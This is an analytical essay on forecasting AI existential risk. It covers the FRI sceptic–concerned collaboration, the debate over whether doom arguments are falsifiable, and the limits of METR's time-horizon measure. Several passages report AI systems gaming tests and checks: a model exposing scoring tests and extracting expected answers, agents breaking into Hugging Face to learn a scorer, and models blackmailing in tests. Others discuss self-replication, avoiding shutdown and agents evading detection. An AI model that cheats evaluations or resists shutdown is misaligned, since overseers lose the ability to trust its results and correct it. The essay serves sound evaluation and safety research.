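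Epoch can measure the growth of compute reasonably well, but a moderate error would change the date by only a year or two. The date depends much more on R, which nobody can measure in advance. (The formula also assumes a constant growth rate, although budgets can't grow fourfold a year for long.) Measurements can still provide evidence against some values of R. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the childhood anchor and did not transform the economy, which suggests that this anchor was too low, though Cotra had given it little weight.

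### Why early arrival could change the later premises

Treating the premises as separate probably understates how much trend data can change the risk estimate. Carlsmith gave only 40% to the premise about how hard safe systems are to build, partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress. Anyone who now expects APS systems within five years loses most of that reason for optimism.

The speed of progress may matter as much as the date. Carlsmith expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people to the danger before AI became too capable to contain. Responses such as recalls, laws or international agreements take time, and there may be too little of it if capabilities grow very quickly after the first serious failure, perhaps because AI is doing much of the research. Trackers can help because they measure how fast AI is improving as well as what it can do.

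Suppose someone becomes certain that APS systems are coming soon and therefore raises the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 by ten percentage points each. Carlsmith's total then becomes about 14%. But if the same news frightens governments into acting, and this person instead lowers those three probabilities by ten points each, the total falls below 4%, which is less than Carlsmith's original estimate. Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on how people react, which nobody can infer from a capability trend.

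Carlsmith was not confident that people would react well to warnings of AI misbehaviour. More capable systems may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so the warnings could stop while the danger remains. He compared the problem to climate change, which the world still hasn't solved, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

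In a February 2026 survey, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak. The organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees about both, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The correlation between the two estimates was −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If early arrival made catastrophe much more likely, one would expect a stronger correlation.

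This result is weak evidence about how much timelines matter. With 59 people, it is just about compatible with a true correlation of zero. The true relationship could also be stronger than the sample shows, because everyone in it expected AGI between 2027 and 2045, and people who expect AGI in the 2100s are unlikely to attend such a summit. Still, people with these similar timelines gave risk estimates from 5% to 95%, so most of that disagreement must come from something other than timelines.

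### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

FRI tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk by getting people on both sides to work together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this "adversarial collaboration", which followed the 2022 tournament. It ran through April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI.

The researchers chose sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. For the concerned group, they looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, including people from Epoch.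 Because FRI picked the participants for disagreeing, the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most attended sessions where they could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

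FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over a large and prosperous population would not have counted.

After eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had done so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4, a large advance in capability, had just come out, and more people were taking the risk seriously.

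The groups seemed to understand each other's positions. In a survey after the project, each could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made this argument, so the sceptics may not have heard it often. The argument still matters for how people use Carlsmith's method, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe makes survival look like the default, while multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival makes catastrophe look like the default.

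Both the sceptics and the concerned participants expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Because the sceptics already thought such AI was likely, a trend that proved it was coming would multiply their estimate of existential risk by only about 1.1.

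FRI asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included large falls in population or well-being. Part of the dispute was therefore about how long people would stay in charge once AI was better than them at most cognitive work, which trend data can't yet show.

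The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from a difference in what each group found convincing. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

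### What an answer is worth

FRI wanted to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising questions and longer forecasts on four.

They judged each question by its value of information, which is how much someone expects the answer to change their estimate. A question scores highly if the answer could change the estimate a lot and the person is unsure what it will be. A question about a dramatic event scores poorly if the event almost certainly won't happen.

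Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They think there is a 30% chance that the answer to some question will be "yes", and a "yes" would raise their estimate to 30%. They must then lower it if the answer is "no", because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely they are, have to average 20%:

0.20 = (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.70 × new estimate after "no")

The estimate after "no" is about 15.7%. This person expects their estimate to move by about 6 percentage points on average, up or down, but can't predict the direction well enough to change it today.

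Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, since a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published figures match this formula:

value of information = H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)

Here p is the present estimate, c is the chance of a "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates after "yes" and "no". H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) measures uncertainty, which is zero when someone is certain and highest when they think the chances are even. Dividing the result by H(p) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove. In the example, a question that sounded important would remove only about 2.5%.

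Sceptics face a tighter limit on how much they can expect their estimates to change. Someone who puts existential risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because their estimate should then already be higher. Small expected changes therefore partly follow from this arithmetic, and don't prove that sceptics are stubborn.

Many familiar questions about AI were nearly useless, and six had no value at all for the median participant in either group. These six included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, whether AI alone would write successful apps and academic articles, and whether the government would require testing before release. More than half the participants in each group thought economic growth had little to do with AI risk, and some noted that America had grown that fast in the late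 1990s.

Several measures of capability were weak for a similar reason. Both groups already expected AI to become very capable and disagreed about whether that would be dangerous, so seeing it happen would tell them little. On the question about AI coding, sceptics gave a 70% chance of a "yes" and concerned participants gave 65%, so a "yes" would have surprised few of them. The median sceptic's risk estimate would be 0.12% whatever the answer, and learning the answer would remove about 0.5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty. Questions about AI solving new mathematical problems or becoming good at forecasting were no more informative.

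Learning whether economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 would remove almost 9% of the concerned group's uncertainty, more than the answer to any question that resolves by 2030. But the answer was likely to widen the gap between the groups. One concerned participant said it would be reassuring if humanity survived such a year, because very advanced AI would have arrived without killing everyone.

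For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The concerned participants' median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Sceptics would raise their estimates to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put extinction from AI at 5% or more. This may be sensible, since trusted people probably have good reasons for changing their minds. It also means that a tracker's data may affect estimates mostly indirectly, by first persuading a few respected people.

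### The crux that METR could settle

The best question for narrowing the disagreement between concerned participants and sceptics was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

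Rosenberg and colleagues considered all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. For 49 of them, some version of this question was the best way to reduce their disagreement. The researchers illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the range:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR reports these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
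| If it doesn't by 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance of a "yes". The researchers put the expected gap at 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than now. (Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, or slightly less than 5%.)

Almost all of the benefit comes from the possibility that METR finds nothing. If years passed without these abilities appearing, the concerned participant would worry less. If METR did find them (a "yes"), this pair would be further apart than before. A "yes" would affect the typical sceptic much more than the sceptic in the table, raising the sceptics' median from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's median after a "yes" was 25%, so the ratio between the medians would shrink from 250 to 25, but they would still be 24 percentage points apart. Some concerned participants would find a "yes" reassuring, because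 it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

METR's published findings do not seem to meet the question's criteria yet. In its May 2026 report, METR judged that agents could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down. Agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but that fell short of copying themselves and surviving. It is unclear whether anyone has formally judged the question, which stays open for another four years.

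People could find it hard to agree on a future judgement. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have all three abilities "but only barely", and that a positive finding might lead people to improve their safeguards. METR could help by stating how much resistance a model must overcome to count as able to avoid shutdown.

Epoch could help answer the second-ranked question, which was whether the compute needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month by 2030. Ordinary, steady progress in efficiency would not count. Participants saw such a sudden fall as a sign that AI was improving itself. The concerned group gave it about a 15% chance and the sceptics 2%.

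The project had 22 participants, so most of the rankings could easily change if it were repeated. FRI also asked about each crux separately, but several surprising events together might change someone's mind even if none would alone. Even so, no single question about the years to 2030 came close to explaining the disagreement.

### Whether any evidence would count

Some critics think that people worried about existential risk from AI barely change their estimates in response to evidence, because the theory behind those estimates makes no predictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three critics left Epoch to found the automation company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer.

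Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI with preferences very different from human ones, and that such AI will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can offer an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they think a theory about how training works should make testable predictions about today's models. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same argument could be used to suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office of secretly planning to poison everyone.

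Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues object that people do all these things too, so the examples fit human-like motives better than alien ones. A reader replied that this hardly matters, since a human who became superintelligent could also be very dangerous. The reply seems right about risk, but it gives up the part of the book's argument that Barnett and colleagues were attacking.

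Another reader defended arguments from logic on the grounds that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and that critics dismiss simple laboratory versions of it as artificial. This is a fair complaint, but a theory still has to make predictions. The rule behind value of information also applies here. If Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail and cheating as evidence that AI has dangerous drives, they must count the absence of such behaviour as evidence against it.

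A year without alarming AI behaviour can deserve very little weight, though. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 5% chance that next year's models will do something alarming enough to raise their estimate to 50%. If that doesn't happen, they should lower their estimate only to about 18.4%. Many such years would add up, but a series of friendly chatbots does not refute the concern as decisively as Barnett and colleagues suggest.

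FRI's results show that the charge does not apply to everyone who worries about AI. The concerned participants named several developments that would lower their estimates, and said by how much. The median would fall from 25% to 8% if researchers could build a good language model that reliably never described violence, and explain in theory why it never would. It would fall to 2% if experts agreed on a solution in principle to the alignment problem. However, the concerned side would choose those experts, so sceptics might reasonably doubt that the test was independent. Carlsmith also chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or proved false.

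Eight months after the essay, agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a scorer worked. The attack fits well with Barnett and colleagues' earlier view that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as "reward hacking", where a model exploits the way people score it. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers don't reliably get what they train for. This shows how hard it is to find evidence that both sides would interpret in the same way. For a useful test, both sides would need to write down in advance what they expect of the next generation of agents.

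Capability trends are more directly relevant to another part of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares believe people will get only one try at controlling superintelligence, because no method can be tested on an AI that could kill everyone until it is too late. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and that people can find and correct problems along the way. Smooth trends give this argument some support, because they make a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable AI less likely.

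Gradual progress can still be fast. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. By comparison, the European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

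## What the time-horizon trend does and does not measure

Many estimates of how fast AI agents are improving come from METR's time horizon. *AI 2027* uses it in part of its forecast, and Sequoia uses it in its advice to founders. METR calculates the horizon from software tasks that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. People also use it to support claims about jobs, AGI and catastrophe, but the tasks cover those subjects much less well than they cover software.

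### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks. One that takes people three seconds is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores all the answers.

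METR timed people on most of the tasks. For the longer ones it hired contractors from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful attempts at each task, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. They ignored failed attempts, and they estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions. Then they ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its results:

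p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI runs. On tasks they can do, AI agents are usually several times faster than people.

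Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on these tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures are enough to work out its slope. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

β = ln 4 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405 per doubling of task length

A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1. On the same curve, the task would have to be shorter than 289 minutes by

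ln 19 / 0.405 ≈ 7.3 doublings

which gives a 95% horizon of just under two minutes. The 99% horizon would be about seven seconds.

These last two figures are not believable. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker model with horizons of about 59 and 15 minutes, gives a 99% horizon of nearly 40 seconds. Opus 4.5 surely didn't get worse at very short tasks. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's results on long tasks affect its estimated success on short ones. If a new model gets better at the hardest tasks, the curve can become flatter, which can lower the model's estimated horizon at high success rates.

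The effect also works in the other direction. METR (2026) rescored a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, counting every failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success. This made its performance strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Both horizons changed because a few odd failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve used to calculate them.

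When Thomas Kwa listed the method's limitations for METR in January 2026, he explained what measuring a 99% horizon would take. METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect model would score 98% and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero. METR doesn't have nearly enough tasks for this, so it publishes only the 50% and 80% figures.

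### Doubling times since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January and measured 14 models on it. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, the figure METR had reached by then with the original tasks. Growth since 2023 looked faster than before:

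| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The last column is a simple extrapolation from the horizon of Opus 4.5 on the expanded tasks, which was 320 minutes at its release in November 2025. It assumes that the doubling time in the third column continues for about five doublings, until the horizon reaches 167 hours. The dates differ by 17 months depending only on which past models the forecaster includes.

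Some of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's choice of tasks. With the expanded suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that if METR's estimates of how long the rest take are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

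Any single model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the expanded tasks runs from 170 to 729 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress happened.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own analysis. The software had been penalising steep curves, and removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That would delay the dates in the table by two months at most. METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models further:

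| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 |
| Fit a different type of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allow for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

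Almost all of the drop on private tasks came from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks, a kind that Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR concludes that a handful of tasks can change a model's score substantially. Training on the public tasks could also produce such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a warning to the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Five months later, Mythos was still the last model on the chart. The doubling times in the table therefore describe progress up to the end of 2025, and METR has no comparably reliable trend for the models released since.

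### When a model cheats

METR (2026) found a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with its standard set-up. In some tasks, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

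METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated what would happen if it didn't:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest is about 24 times as long. That gap, which depends entirely on the scoring rule, is four and a half doublings, or some 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

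How to score a cheating attempt depends on the question. A business wants to know whether the model will do the work it was given, so it would count cheating as a failure. Someone worried about loss of control may care just as much that the model can find and exploit a hidden weakness in a computer system. But breaking into a scoring program shows only that skill, and the model might have failed the task if it had tried to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success would overstate the model's engineering skill.

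METR still had to assess whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, citing other benchmark results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is a reasonable guide to what a typical new model can do, but it is poor evidence that a particular model hasn't jumped ahead of it, so METR needed the other benchmark results to check for such a jump.

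### Whose hours METR counts

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the human times are too poor to support any conclusion. The longer tasks come mainly from a set called HCAST, for which METR recruited testers largely through its employees' professional contacts. METR used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks and a few others, or about three per task. Witkin objects that researchers cannot generalise from such a small, non-random group to software engineers, let alone to "humans". METR also paid the testers by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task got one.

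METR had not commented when Witkin's article appeared, but its researchers have addressed most of these points elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues think the payments also had the opposite effect, shortening the measured times, because testers could earn more by giving up on a hard task and starting another. METR counts only successful attempts, so it leaves out many of the slow ones. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

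For some tasks, METR had no successful attempts and relied on estimates. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor says METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of their task and 10 for the hard version. METR had based the estimate mainly on hours reported by a tester whom the contributor recruited, and both earned more if the hours were higher. The contributor then repeated METR's analysis without any estimated tasks and was surprised to get almost the same trend. The estimated tasks were mostly ones that the AI models of the time failed anyway, but they matter much more for recent models.

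Witkin's best evidence comes from METR's own paper, in which Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems in METR's code to both contractors and the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Witkin thinks this shows that METR has inflated the human times. METR replies that a horizon should be read as the time needed by a skilled person who is new to a project, such as a freelancer. On that reading the figures are sound, but they are easy to misuse. If the same ratios applied generally, Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon would correspond to between 18 minutes and just over an hour of work for someone who knew the code.

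Kwa and colleagues argue that such errors hardly affect the trend. If every human completion time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin answers that the errors are probably larger for long tasks, since expertise saves more time on an eight-hour project than on a three-minute one.

This matters more for the recent trend than for the long-run one. Suppose the human times are accurate for tasks of a few seconds or minutes but five times too long for the tasks that Opus 4.5 can do. Correcting the error would lengthen the doubling time from about six months to seven and a half on a line from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, to Opus 4.5. On a line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5, it would lengthen the doubling time from about five months to nearly eight. The long-run trend would remain, but without the recent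 acceleration. Witkin is therefore too pessimistic in saying that people can learn almost nothing from the graph, but his objection is serious for anyone who forecasts from the shortest doubling times.

Even perfectly measured human times would help only if they were a good guide to how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from which models had solved it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold improvement. Difficulty may have barely risen in that range because, on some short tasks, testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters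 of their time reading the instructions.

Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth. They estimated each model's overall ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, a plot of these estimates looked almost identical to METR's chart. That supports using the chart to compare models, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

### Reliability and work outside software

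Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responded to the reaction to the Mythos estimate in May 2026. He pointed out that a graph of 50% success doesn't show whether performance is reliable, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of generative AI. He also objected to the assumption that growth will continue because it has so far, giving the example of a baby that doubles in weight in its first four months but doesn't keep doubling until college.

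METR responds to doubts about reliability by noting that the 80% horizon has grown just as fast as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days in the original data. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, a lag of about 14 to 18 months. Its growth is good evidence that models are becoming more reliable, but not that they will soon be reliable enough to work unsupervised. Kwa accepts that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

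A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can predict which tasks such a model will complete can get a lot of reliable work out of it.

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why AI had automated so little if it could do hour-long tasks. His main answer was that time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. On a test of simple computer use, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems succeeded little more than 40% of the time. Real work also depends on context that a model doesn't have. An AI can write a polite email, but it can't answer a question about a job without knowing what was said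 at a meeting and what the sender wants.

Kwa broadly agreed about the differences between domains. METR later found similar horizons in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for vision-based computer use. At one doubling every seven months, computer use would be three to four years behind. Kwa expected AI to find economically realistic tasks harder by a constant factor and to improve at them at about the same rate. Ho accepted that AI was improving exponentially on the kinds of task that software benchmarks measure, so the two mainly disagree about how much other work will follow the same trend.

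The evidence within METR's own suite is mixed. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Witkin notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks. Even METR's messier tasks, though, are tidy compared with most jobs, because software has to be able to score them.

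### Developers who were slower with AI

METR has also tested whether AI helps people with real work. In an early 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

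The best models had a time horizon of about an hour by then, so the result shows that time horizon can be a poor predictor of usefulness. Part of the gap arises because maintainers work faster on their own projects than contractors would. A task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer a few minutes, and writing instructions for the model and checking its work could take just as long. A pull request for a large project also has to meet standards of style, testing and documentation that automatic scoring usually doesn't measure.

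METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises posts that reported the results as a proven 18% boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data unreliable.

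Developers had come to depend on AI, which weakened the second trial. Many did not want to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

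Most of these problems hide the cases in which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. This matches the direction of the time-horizon trend, but the trial can't show whether developers' productivity has grown at a similar rate. Enthusiastic developers' own accounts can't show this either, because the first group misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

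### What the trend can support about risk

In November 2025, METR used the trend to argue that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too weak to pose much risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and escaping control. The model's 50% horizon was 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the trend. A horizon twice as long would probably not have changed METR's conclusion, so METR could tolerate a large error in the estimate.

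That argument no longer works for the best models. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in the suite, METR can put a lower limit on its ability but not a useful upper limit, which reassurance requires. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to create and to test on people. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that, for tasks longer than the current ones, difficulty may not keep rising in the same way with the time people need to complete them.

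The trend fairly strongly supports the claim that AI will soon do much longer pieces of self-contained software work. This matters for existential risk mainly because AI research consists partly of such work. But a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. Kwa points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work that AI automates, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To estimate the speed-up, researchers need to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

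Forecasts of an AI takeover depend on abilities that METR's task suite hardly tests. An AI attempting a takeover would face people trying to stop it, and one mistake might expose it. METR's tasks involve no other agents, rarely punish a single error, and mostly take place in environments that change only when the model acts. A one-month horizon on these tasks does not establish that a model could carry out a month-long plan against opponents.

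The success rate that matters also depends on the threat. An attacker who can try a hundred companies needs only one success, so a model that fails half the time, or much more often, could do great harm. An agent that must stay hidden needs to be far more reliable. If it takes 50 actions and has a 99% chance of escaping notice each time, it has only about a 60% chance of staying undetected throughout. The 50% horizon may therefore understate the risk from the attacker's model and overstate the risk from the hidden agent.

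METR can also learn about models' behaviour by watching how they attempt the tasks. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI and outside testers would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it.

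## Whether funding, staffing and belief bias the findings

METR has to decide how to score cheating, whose working times to trust and which tasks to include. Other trackers face similar questions, many of which have more than one reasonable answer. A tracker that kept choosing the answer its donors or staff preferred could mislead people without inventing any data.

Critics suspect that donors and clients influence these choices, that trackers hire people who think alike, or that staff find what they already expect to find. Each of these would leave different traces:

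| Possible source of bias | Distortion it predicts | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors worried about AI risk | AI looks fast and dangerous | Compare results with those of groups that have other donors |
| AI companies as clients | The client's models look capable and safe | Test the models on material the client has never seen |
| Recruitment | Staff share blind spots, even if nobody puts pressure on them | See where staff come from, where they go and what they disagree about |
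| Belief | Close calls go the way staff expect | Check whether mistakes mostly run in one direction |

AI companies and donors worried about AI risk both have some reason to like evidence that AI is advancing quickly, because it makes the companies' products look more attractive and the donors' cause more urgent. So although the two groups would want different answers about danger, an organisation that tracks AI and takes money from both can't assume that their influences cancel out, at least on capability trends.

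### Who pays

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Its *Our funding* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount add up to about $50 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of that, or about 96%. Nearly half of its total was a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The smaller donors include Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime supporter of work on existential risk, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave $200,000 towards a new benchmark.

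Epoch also does paid work. Its clients and partners include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the European Union's AI Office, the hedge fund Bridgewater and an investment arm of Sequoia, for which it studied trends in reinforcement learning. Epoch names these organisations but does not say how much each paid. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so that it will have more to spend if AI turns out to matter a great deal. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a small financial interest in the AI boom it measures.

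METR takes no money from AI companies. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a group of donors that TED brings together), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving as a donor, but its list is incomplete.

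METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, once described these donations as one of METR's conflicting incentives. At that time METR accepted them from all but senior decision-makers, and they made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

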